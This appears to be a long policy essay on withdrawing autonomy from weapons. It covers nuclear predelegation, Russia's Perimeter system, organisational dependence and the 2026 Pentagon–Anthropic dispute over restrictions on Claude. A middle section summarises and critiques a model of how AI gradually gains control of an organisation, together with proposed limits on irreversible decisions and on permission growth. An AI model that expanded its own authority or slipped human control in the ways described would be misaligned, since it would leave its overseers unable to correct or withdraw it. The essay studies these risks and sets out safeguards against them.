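Some people want weapons that can disobey. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel uses "refusal" to mean that a system rejects or departs from an instruction to stay true to a higher goal. A chatbot does this when it declines to explain how to make mustard gas. A weapon might refuse to destroy a target because too many civilians are nearby.

A weapon that can refuse orders could save civilians' lives when its operator is angry or mistaken, or has not noticed them. Amnesty International has objected to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that weapons that could refuse one would be less objectionable.

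Holland Michel worries that preventing people from breaking the law is different from enabling them to follow it. If an officer orders an unlawful attack and the weapon refuses, the result may look like compliance, but the officer did not choose to comply. Holland Michel calls this "some third thing" between compliance and violation, and thinks it will make legal and moral standards for human control harder to meet.

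The objection has some force if an army relies on refusal as an excuse for careless orders. It seems weaker if refusal is a last safeguard. The officer has still made a decision and can answer for it, just as someone who pulls the trigger of a gun that jams can answer for doing so. It matters more to the people near the target that the attack did not happen.

However, a weapon that wrongly refuses to stop may kill someone, whereas one that wrongly refuses to attack usually leaves the commander free to try something else. Refusing to attack could still be disastrous for a ship with a missile coming at it.

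A stop order should not have to pass a legal test either. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) emphasise in *Programmed to Obey* that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. They argue that people's freedom to hold back is essential to humanity in war, even if machines follow the rules better than soldiers do. A commander may call off a lawful attack out of pity for retreating conscripts, but a weapon that obeyed stop orders only when the law required them would continue the attack.

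Sahoo's framework requires agents to defer to an operator's explicit override unless doing so would violate a built-in safety constraint. This exception could let a drone refuse an order that would send it into a crowd, but designers would have to keep it narrow. If an operator aborts an attack over a town, the drone might reasonably divert from an unsafe landing site to an empty field, but it should not be able to select the original target as the safest place to land.

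## What does nuclear command show about delegation that cannot be taken back?

American presidents secretly delegated authority to use nuclear weapons for more than 30 years, and theirs is the longest record of what happens when a government wants such authority back. A few generals and admirals, but no computers, could order a nuclear strike in an emergency without asking the president. None of them ever did, and any of them would have understood an order withdrawing the authority. Presidents still took decades to end the arrangement, and the public record doesn't make clear whether they ended all of it.

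### Always and never

Governments want nuclear weapons to work every time the right person orders their use, and at no other time. Many steps towards one goal make the other harder to reach, a problem that Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, calls the always/never dilemma. If only the president can order retaliation, an enemy may be able to prevent it by destroying Washington. Retaliation would still be possible after the president's death if military officers could order it too, but any of those officers might act on a false alarm.

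In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) quotes Feaver's description of nuclear command as "an incremental, almost trial-and-error kind of approach". Officials adopted a measure, discovered unintended effects, and partly reversed it. Advance delegation is probably the clearest example of this pattern.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. The country had almost no early warning and no fast way to send a president's order to its forces. Eisenhower suggested to his advisers that a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would use every weapon he had.

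Broader instructions followed in late 1959 for the heads of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles. The public knows this mainly because the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, spent years forcing the release of the documents. Its *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gives the chronology.

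Eisenhower attached conditions to the authority he delegated. According to Burr (2001), the instructions covered only major attacks, such as a submarine launching a missile at the United States or a large assault on American forces abroad. Commanders could act only if they had no time or no means to reach the president, and their authority lasted "only until it is possible" to reach him or a successor. A 1957 draft on the website The President and the Bomb allowed commanders to use only the size and number of weapons necessary, and only against necessary military targets. It also required them to report any use to the president immediately.

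The limits were looser where a mistake seemed less likely to start a general war. Commanders could attack incoming bombers, or submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting anyone. According to the National Security Archive, if Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas, a commander who could not reach the president could use nuclear weapons against those forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. Eisenhower's officials also considered how to recall forces, although ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Atlantic commander to warn crewed retaliatory forces that they might have to turn back before reaching their targets.

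A cautious designer makes a drone lose its permission to attack when its radio link fails. Under Eisenhower's instructions, by contrast, losing contact with Washington was one of the things that gave a commander authority to use nuclear weapons. That authority ended when contact returned, but until then nobody could withdraw it.

Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the government in the late 1950s, writes that communications between Washington and the Pacific failed daily (Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine Summary*). Under the declassified wording, lost contact alone did not let a commander use the delegated authority. An attack also had to be under way, but a commander who couldn't reach Washington would have had to judge that with much less information than usual.

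Eisenhower saw the danger in letting the authority spread. He thought that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions and certify that they had shown them to no one else. Ellsberg found that commanders had nonetheless passed the authority on to subordinates, with Eisenhower's permission. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) reports that it eventually reached officers of about two-star rank. One of them, later deputy commander of Strategic Air Command, had been a superior of Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command. He told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out attack on his own authority.

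Suppose seven officers hold the authority, and each has one chance in 10,000 a year of using it wrongly. Their combined risk is about 0.07% a year. If each officer passes the authority to five equally reliable subordinates, 42 people hold it and the risk rises to about 0.42% a year, even if no single decision to share it looks reckless.

### What Kennedy and Johnson did

In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President John F. Kennedy, warned him that a subordinate commander could "start the thermonuclear holocaust" on his own if Russian forces made a major move and he couldn't reach the White House. Kennedy left the instructions that allowed this in place, and they stayed in force through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. Ellsberg, who had also alerted the White House, thought Kennedy was reluctant to reverse a decision by a "great commander".

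In January 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also objected that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, so he wanted only the president to decide. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's delegation, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same".

That version, code-named Furtherance, let commanders attack the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc after a surprise attack if they could reach neither the president nor a successor. A general on the Joint Staff confirmed that this meant every country allied with Moscow or Beijing, and that only Yugoslavia would be spared. The main US war plan already allowed a president to leave China out of an attack, but the National Security Archive (2018) notes that Johnson took four more years to give commanders the same choice. If a Soviet attack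 had killed him in 1966, his generals would have had instructions to destroy China in response.

Johnson revised Furtherance in October 1968. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the old plan as nearly automatic, although a general would still have had to give the order. The old plan called for a full nuclear response even to a conventional or accidental attack. Under the new instructions, commanders could make a limited strike on the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Johnson that the old version "was dangerous," according to meeting notes released by the National Security Archive. The military chiefs agreed with the change.

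Johnson approved the change the next day, 15 October, but it could not take effect until every commander concerned had been briefed, which happened on 4 November. The instructions that his advisers had just called dangerous therefore stayed in force for at least 20 more days, even though the commanders could be reached and nobody was jamming their telephones.

### Why it was hard to withdraw

Secrecy protected the arrangement from the people most likely to question it. Burr writes that even experts preparing top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear communications could not discuss the arrangement freely. When Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 presidential campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

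Withdrawing delegation also left presidents with the problem it was meant to solve. Blair doubted that a president would survive a Soviet first strike and manage to order retaliation. Without delegation, a president who shared that doubt had a strong reason to launch on warning, meaning before the incoming warheads landed. In Blair's timeline for a Russian missile attack, officers brief the president about nine minutes after launch, and the president has to choose a response by about minute 17. Delegation relieved some of that pressure, so withdrawing it made a mistaken launch by a commander less likely but perhaps made a president more likely to launch on a false warning.

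Better equipment eventually made withdrawal easier. Knight-Boyle credits better warning, communications and planning, as well as a growing belief among officials that, in the words of a former head of US Strategic Command, "the risks outweighed the benefits".

Accounts differ on when, or whether, the delegation of nuclear authority ended. Knight-Boyle writes that the last formal authority, which allowed the head of North American air defence to use low-yield weapons under severe restrictions, apparently ended in 1992. Blair dates the rollback to about 1993 under President Bill Clinton, and says that William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, confirmed it. But unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* said in 1998 that some elements still existed, and Ellsberg thought that every later president had almost certainly continued the practice.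 Blair's version seems the most reliable, because he names an official who helped make the change. Burr wrote as late as 2012 that the public record did not show whether any delegation survived.

Even if officers lost their delegated authority to launch, they kept all the means of doing so for several years. Blair says that Clinton and Perry left the codes for authorising and unlocking the weapons dispersed within the military. A missile crew that received a correctly coded order would not know whether the president had approved it. Submarine crews could technically launch their missiles without an outside code until 1997, according to Knight-Boyle.

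The same gap can arise during a war. Blair and Weiner (2020) imagine a president who approves one limited nuclear strike, hurries to a helicopter and hopes not to have to approve another. They warn that by then the president may have unintentionally authorised further strikes.

### Threats that nobody can withdraw

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to withdraw authority can be a strength. A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by retaliating, since it would not bring back the dead. An enemy who expects the country's leaders to see this may doubt their threat to retaliate, and attack. If the leaders have made it impossible to back down, the enemy has no reason to hope that they will. Schelling compared such commitments to an army burning the bridge behind it to show that it will not retreat.

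The argument holds only if the enemy knows about the commitment and believes in it. The enemy must also control whether the threat is carried out, because a threat that can be carried out by accident can punish people who have done nothing to provoke it.

Eisenhower's delegation largely failed the first condition because it was secret. Ellsberg points out that both superpowers hid their arrangements for retaliation, which weakened the deterrence those arrangements were supposed to provide. Secret delegation may still have reassured American leaders that someone would retaliate, but they ran the risk of an unauthorised launch without getting most of the benefit that Schelling described.

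The physicist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme case, a "doomsday machine" that would kill everyone on earth if an enemy attacked. In 1960 he thought he could design one within ten years at a relatively low cost. He rejected it because it would be too inflexible and automatic, and because a single failure would kill too many people.

Schelling's argument gives little support to making ordinary autonomous weapons irrevocable. The fact that nobody can recall a drone can't deter a tank crew that doesn't know the drone is coming.

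### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system somewhat like Kahn's machine, but with people inside it. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. The system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985. As Hoffman describes it, three things had to happen before it could order a strike:

1. The leadership switched the system on, for example during a crisis.
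2. The system lost contact with the leadership.
3. Sensors detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shaking ground.

Officers in a deep bunker would then launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of nuclear warheads. As they flew across the country, the rockets would broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear missiles.

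People disagree about how much the officers decided. Yarynich said the officers had to act before anything was launched, which would make Perimeter semi-automatic. Soviet designers also considered a version without people, but according to Hoffman, the leadership did not adopt it. Popular articles still often describe Perimeter as fully automatic. Ellsberg calls it a "system of delegation", which fits Yarynich's account better.

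But having officers in the bunker doesn't show that they would have exercised much judgment. They would have had no superior to ask and little information beyond their instruments, and refusing would have meant going against their training under extreme stress. The same was true of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, though they could at least talk to a neighbouring battery.

The leaders who switched on Perimeter could revoke it as long as they were alive and in contact. Once they were dead, only the officers could stop it. Yarynich saw it as a safety measure, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once. Blair saw the same benefit in American delegation. The argument is serious, but it assumes that leaders in a crisis would trust the system enough to wait.

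The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Russia has not published enough about the current system to show how much of it is automatic.

### Can automatic retaliation make a country safer?

Suppose a country faces a 0.5% chance of nuclear attack each year. It installs a fully automatic system that deters some enemies and cuts this to 0.2%, but there is also a 0.4% chance each year that the system launches by mistake and starts a nuclear war:

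risk without the system = 0.5%

risk with the system = 0.2% + 0.4% = 0.6%

These figures are invented, but they show how Schelling could be right about deterrence while the country ends up in more danger. Attacks become less than half as likely, but the total risk still rises. If the figures stayed the same for 50 years, the chance of at least one nuclear war in that time would be about 26%, up from about 22%.

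The system makes the country safer only if it reduces the chance of attack by more than the chance of a false launch. Here the reduction is 0.3 percentage points, so the result reverses if the chance of a false launch is below 0.3%. At 0.1%, the total risk would fall to 0.3%. The result also reverses if the original chance of attack is high enough. If the system still cuts that chance by three-fifths and the chance of a false launch stays at 0.4%, the break-even point is an original chance of about 0.67%. With an original chance of 1%, the total risk would fall to 0.8%.

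If an officer must approve the launch and would stop half of the false ones, the chance of a false launch falls to 0.2% and the total to 0.4%, which is better than having no system. But an enemy might guess that the officer could also refuse after a real attack. If that raises the chance of attack from 0.2% to 0.3%, the total goes back up to 0.5%, which is no better than having no system.

Switching the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet leadership apparently intended with Perimeter, would shorten the time in which it could launch in error. This may reduce the risk less than expected, because people and software are most likely to mistake a fault for an attack during a crisis.

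Nobody can measure these probabilities well. Ellsberg lists particularly serious false alarms in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. A system that launched whenever it received a warning of incoming missiles would have a terrible record, though Perimeter's conditions were stricter. Before accepting such a system, I would want very strong evidence that false launches were rarer than prevented attacks, and I find it hard to see how a government could get that evidence without running the risk.

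### An American "dead hand"?

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated nuclear response system for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article for War on the Rocks. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles might soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. Under their proposal, artificial intelligence could carry out responses the president had chosen in advance.

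They identified a real problem, since Blair also worried that missiles launched from close to the coast might reach Washington without any warning. But less time for the president also means less time to discover that a warning is false, and speeding up retaliation doesn't solve that. A country can instead make its forces and communications better able to survive an attack, so it doesn't have to respond within minutes. Blair wanted the United States to do this and to give up launch on warning.

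The proposal found little official support. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, generally wanted the armed forces to use more AI, but not in nuclear command and control.

### What states have promised

The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with it that year. Congress wrote into the defence act for 2025 that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

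On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was important because China had not joined the earlier commitment by the three Western powers. But the statement is political, not a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide a way to check whether either side complies. Biden left office two months later, and its value now depends mostly on whether later leaders choose to honour it. Russia is not a party to either commitment.

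These promises seem to rule out a machine that decides by itself to start a nuclear war. They do not clearly rule out the other arrangements described here, because Eisenhower's commanders, the officers in Perimeter's bunker and a president with seven minutes to respond to a computer's warning are all human. To rule out a delegation that nobody can take back, states would also have to promise that a political leader makes the decision at the time, and that someone can cancel the order until the missiles leave.

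## Can armed forces withdraw autonomy once they depend on it?

A defence minister can quickly order a class of autonomous weapons out of service. Whether the armed forces could still fight effectively depends on their alternatives, which usually get worse the longer they rely on the weapons. American presidents kept their secret nuclear delegation for decades partly because they had no better answer to the problem it addressed. An army could likewise be left without a good alternative to its autonomous drones, even if nobody ever decided to make the delegation permanent.

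### How withdrawal becomes expensive

People lose skills that they stop using, though some skills last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand flying held up well, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display.

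Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found a loss of judgment in medicine too, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

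Neither study involved soldiers, but they suggest that a drone pilot who goes back to manual control might steer well and still misjudge what is on the screen. Patriot officers' skills had narrowed in a similar way by 2003.

An army can retrain people who are out of practice, but it has to replace those who have left. Suppose a brigade replaces 60 drone pilots with software and ten supervisors, and its school can train eight pilots a month. If the brigade then stops using the software, it will need more than six months to replace the missing 50, provided the school still has instructors.

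An army that switched off its drones' autonomy software would need several times as many drones per target, going by CSIS estimates from Ukraine. If it had planned its purchases around the software, it would soon run short of drones.

If an armed force switched off its autonomous weapons, its enemy would not have to do the same. President Donald Trump used a version of this argument in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), writing that competitors employed military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". That may be true, but rival governments can make the same argument, and each one that acts on it gives the others more reason to do so.

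### A model of growing dependence

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, try to formalise how an organisation hands over control without meaning to. They start with the power of each "node", a word they use for people and institutions as well as machines:

decision-energy density = decision rate × average impact × reach

Shu and Wei acknowledge that "energy" is a metaphor. Reach is the number of places where each decision takes effect. Suppose an officer approves two strikes an hour, each with an impact of 10 and a reach of one. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 20. Software that makes 600 small routing decisions an hour, each with an impact of 0.1 and a reach of eight drones, scores 480.

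Shu and Wei then multiply this figure by the share of a node's decisions that take effect and that no one can reverse in substance. If that share is 5% for the software and 100% for the officer, the software still scores higher, at 24 to the officer's 20. In their terms, the software has become the centre of control, even though the officer approves every strike.

The result depends heavily on the impact scores, which have no natural unit. If a strike has an impact of 100 instead of 10, the officer leads 200 to 24. The model is more useful for showing how small automated decisions add up than for deciding who is in charge.

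It attributes dependence to a feedback loop. An organisation sends more tasks to whichever node offers the best quality for its cost and fits best with everything else. Using software improves its fit, because people redesign displays around its output, cut staff and let the old procedures lapse. Use can also improve quality by supplying data for further training. Better fit and quality then attract more tasks.

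Suppose a headquarters sends 55% of its target checks to software because the software is slightly better than its analysts. Shu and Wei suggest dividing tasks by a softmax, a formula that magnifies differences in usefulness. If the headquarters does this, and each side's fit with the rest of the organization improves every round by one unit times its share of the work, the software's share reaches 81% after five rounds and 98% after eight. If a fault then wipes out the software's original advantage, its share falls only to 97%, because the headquarters has by then arranged everything else to suit it.

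This result depends on the rule for dividing tasks. If the headquarters divided them in strict proportion to usefulness, the same improvements in fit would leave the software with 55% of the tasks indefinitely. Shu and Wei therefore show only that dependence can reinforce itself.

To keep people in control, they propose three limits:

- AI has no authority over irreversible decisions.
- AI has no direct control over critical resources.
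- AI cannot expand its own permissions or capacity faster than a fixed rate without outside approval.

According to their "boundary stabilization theorem", the most powerful node will remain a human institution if all three limits are always in force. The theorem's main attraction is that an organisation would not have to prove that its AI is always right.

But the theorem's assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. If only people may authorise irreversible acts and release critical resources, it follows trivially that people control those things. Shu and Wei argue that the limits cap the AI's power, but they don't prove that the cap is lower than the human institution's power. The third limit doesn't even guarantee a cap, because an AI whose authority keeps growing at a slow, permitted rate can eventually exceed any fixed level.

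The theorem is also little help in deciding which autonomous weapons an army could safely adopt. Shu and Wei count the use of force as irreversible and list weapons among the critical resources, so their first two limits rule out all autonomous weapons, even ones like Patriot that a crew can switch to manual control.

Shu and Wei call their lack of field data their most important limitation, but they make predictions that an army could check. If the army were becoming dependent on autonomy, machines would initiate a growing share of its decisions and people would overrule them less often. Override rates could also fall because the software had improved, so the army would need to plant known errors and count how many its operators caught.

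### What the ability to withdraw is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why it matters whether a decision can be undone. They considered whether a government should develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. The government can still build later if it waits, but it cannot restore the area after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information may arrive, being unable to undo the development counts against building now, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

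A decision to field a weapon has the same structure. Suppose a new system brings a gain of 10 if it proves reliable, which has a probability of 0.7, and a loss of 30 if it doesn't. If the army can withdraw an unreliable system, it limits the loss to 8, including the harm done before the withdrawal and the cost of replacing the system:

value if the army cannot withdraw it = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

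value if the army can withdraw it = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6

The weapon is the same in both cases, but the army should field it only if it can withdraw it. Fielding it is no longer worthwhile once the capped loss exceeds about 23 (7 ÷ 0.3).

Dependence can push the loss past that point after the decision is made. If the army lets its pilots go and withdrawal becomes harder, raising the capped loss to 25, the expected value falls to −0.5 even though the weapon hasn't changed. If the army then discovered a fault, it would still withdraw the system, since losing 25 is better than losing 30. If the capped loss rose above 30, the army would do better, by its own accounting, to keep a weapon it knew was unreliable.

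Withdrawal may also fail. If it works with probability *w* and the army otherwise loses the full 30, the system is worth −2 + 6.6*w*, so fielding it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 30%. If withdrawal is certain to work, the army could spend up to 4.6 on keeping it possible, for example by paying spare pilots and holding regular exercises without the software, before it would be better off without the system.

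Arrow and Fisher's argument also supports testing first. With a perfect trial, the army would field the system only if it was reliable, and the expected value would be 7. That is better than 4.6 as long as the delay reduces the value by less than 2.4. For a country at war, a year's delay may well reduce it by more, and no trial is perfect.

These figures are invented, and an army would struggle to estimate real ones. It may also leave out losses that do not appear in its budget, such as harm to civilians in another country, who are among the people most likely to suffer from an unreliable weapon.

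### The American build-up

The United States is now creating the kind of organisation that would make withdrawal harder. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. The project's two leaders issued a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes. They set these dates:

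- 4 December 2026 to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics
- 31 December 2026 to confer with Congress about the command's powers, including over buying equipment
- 7 January 2027 to nominate the first commander
- 1 October 2027 for the command to reach its initial operational capability

A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. But the project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Work on careers is also due to start before talks with Congress finish. Congress can refuse to fund a headquarters, but it will find it harder to reverse the career choices of thousands of people who have trained in robotics.

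Putting autonomous weapons under a single command could make some withdrawals easier. If the same software fault appeared in Army and Navy drones, one commander might be able to ground both. But that commander's budget and mission would depend on autonomous weapons, which would be an incentive not to ground them for long. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns keeping units able to fight without the new systems.

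### Removing one supplier

Dependence on a supplier is easier to observe, because in 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove one. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was the first advanced AI model that the US military approved for classified networks. Analysts used it partly through Maven, a platform run by Palantir that organises intelligence and helps identify targets.

On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over limits on Claude's use, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave agencies that relied on the products, including the Pentagon, six months to stop. In March, people working with the military told Reuters that replacing Claude would be slow (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, Air Force Times, 2026). Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. Others had gone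 back to searching data by hand in Excel. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

The Pentagon's chief information officer permitted exemptions in advance for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*. The exception is sensible, but it protects the uses the military depends on most. A similar exception for autonomous weapons would therefore leave in service the ones that are hardest to withdraw.

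Accounts conflict over how quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of technology, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and some said it was still embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, so it is unclear when Maven switched.

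The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Trump's order and more than a month late. Most weapons would probably be harder to withdraw. OpenAI, Google and xAI all sold competing models, and Michael said that some Maven users preferred the replacements, but an army that withdraws a missile may have no other that fits the launcher.

### Who decides when the software stops?

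Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who may restrict what a military system does. Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei said the company's restrictions concerned broad areas of use "and not operational decision-making" (Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

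The Pentagon held that a company should not decide how an elected government uses a lawful tool. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), officials also pointed to grey areas in what counts as an autonomous weapon or mass surveillance, and thought it unworkable to argue over individual cases with a company. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception, but such a call would be useless to a ship with 15 seconds before impact.

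Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined this claim in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the government had deployed it. The company also could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Its restrictions were contractual, and it had no technical way to enforce them.

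Anthropic therefore had almost no power over the model already in use, though it could train the next version to refuse certain tasks or decline to supply it. A maker in this position may influence what a military adopts, but it can't withdraw a model the military already has.

### Two courts, two laws

The government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. One of the laws concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as one. She also noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

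On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if Anthropic's motives are good (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after deployment, but the majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law was meant for hostile or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

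The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the case was still pending that month. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

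### A ban on outside off switches

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump issued NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that also ordered an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. In it, he told national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. The same clause covers disabling, degrading or materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year.

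There are good reasons for the clause. A company might cut off a system over an unpaid bill, or an enemy might break into the company and use its off switch. Either could kill soldiers who rely on the system to detect incoming missiles. The company also answers to its owners rather than to voters, and would usually know less than a commander about what was happening.

But the maker may be the first to learn of a fault. Suppose a company discovers that an update has made its software confuse buses with troop carriers. Under the clause, the company should not be able to switch the software off itself, so it has to warn the government and wait. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the government could approve a shutdown by the company in advance, because the phrase about approval may apply only to changes. In the White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs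 Historic Directive on AI* (2026), officials applied the phrase to disabling and degrading a system as well.

The appeals court's ruling adds to the pressure against off switches held by suppliers. The National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, the government could treat a software company as a risk merely because it can cut off access for non-payment. A cautious supplier might remove every remote control from its product, including one that could stop a faulty weapon.

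The clause and the ruling both leave the government free to have its own off switch. Trump also required military AI to be controllable, which he defined as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. The clause therefore moves the power to withdraw autonomy into the government. The clause would work best if the Pentagon also had to answer a supplier's safety warning within a fixed time and could suspend the software while it investigated.

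### Systems that forces have given up

Armed forces do abandon systems, including ones they are using in a war. The Pentagon stopped using Claude even though, according to the BBC, analysts regarded it as a critical tool during operations against Iran. This is stronger evidence than the retirement of the anti-ship Tomahawk, which never saw combat. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with another company's AI and kept giving AI the same kinds of work. The Pentagon therefore showed that it could change suppliers, which is much easier than going back to working without AI.

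Finland went further with land mines, the simplest autonomous weapons. It joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2012 and had destroyed its stockpile of about a million by the end of 2015. It did not replace them with a newer kind of automatic mine. The government had time to plan, and when it joined, it did not expect to need the mines soon.

Russia, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Finland, never joined the treaty. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finnish leaders concluded they needed the option of using mines again, and in 2025 their parliament voted to leave. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, but Finland no longer had the mines and would have to make or buy new ones.

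## What do law and policy require about stopping an autonomous weapon?

Finland destroyed its land mines because a treaty it had joined required it to. No comparable treaty covers autonomous weapons in general, so any duty to be able to stop one has to come from the ordinary law of war, government policies or political promises. Very few of these clearly require that people be able to recall a weapon.

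### The duty to call off an attack

The most relevant rule in the law of war is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the attack can be expected to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. If a commander has ordered a strike on a parked tank and a school bus stops beside it, the commander may have to wait until the bus has gone. A ceasefire is not among the listed reasons, so a commander who ignored one would probably break the ceasefire agreement but not this rule.

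Lawyers disagree about what the rule requires when nobody can stop the weapon. On a narrow reading, it binds only people who are still able to stop it. Britain recorded this view when it ratified the protocol in 1998, saying the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". Military practice also supports this reading, since states do not treat an artillery shell as unlawful merely because the gunner can't stop it after firing.

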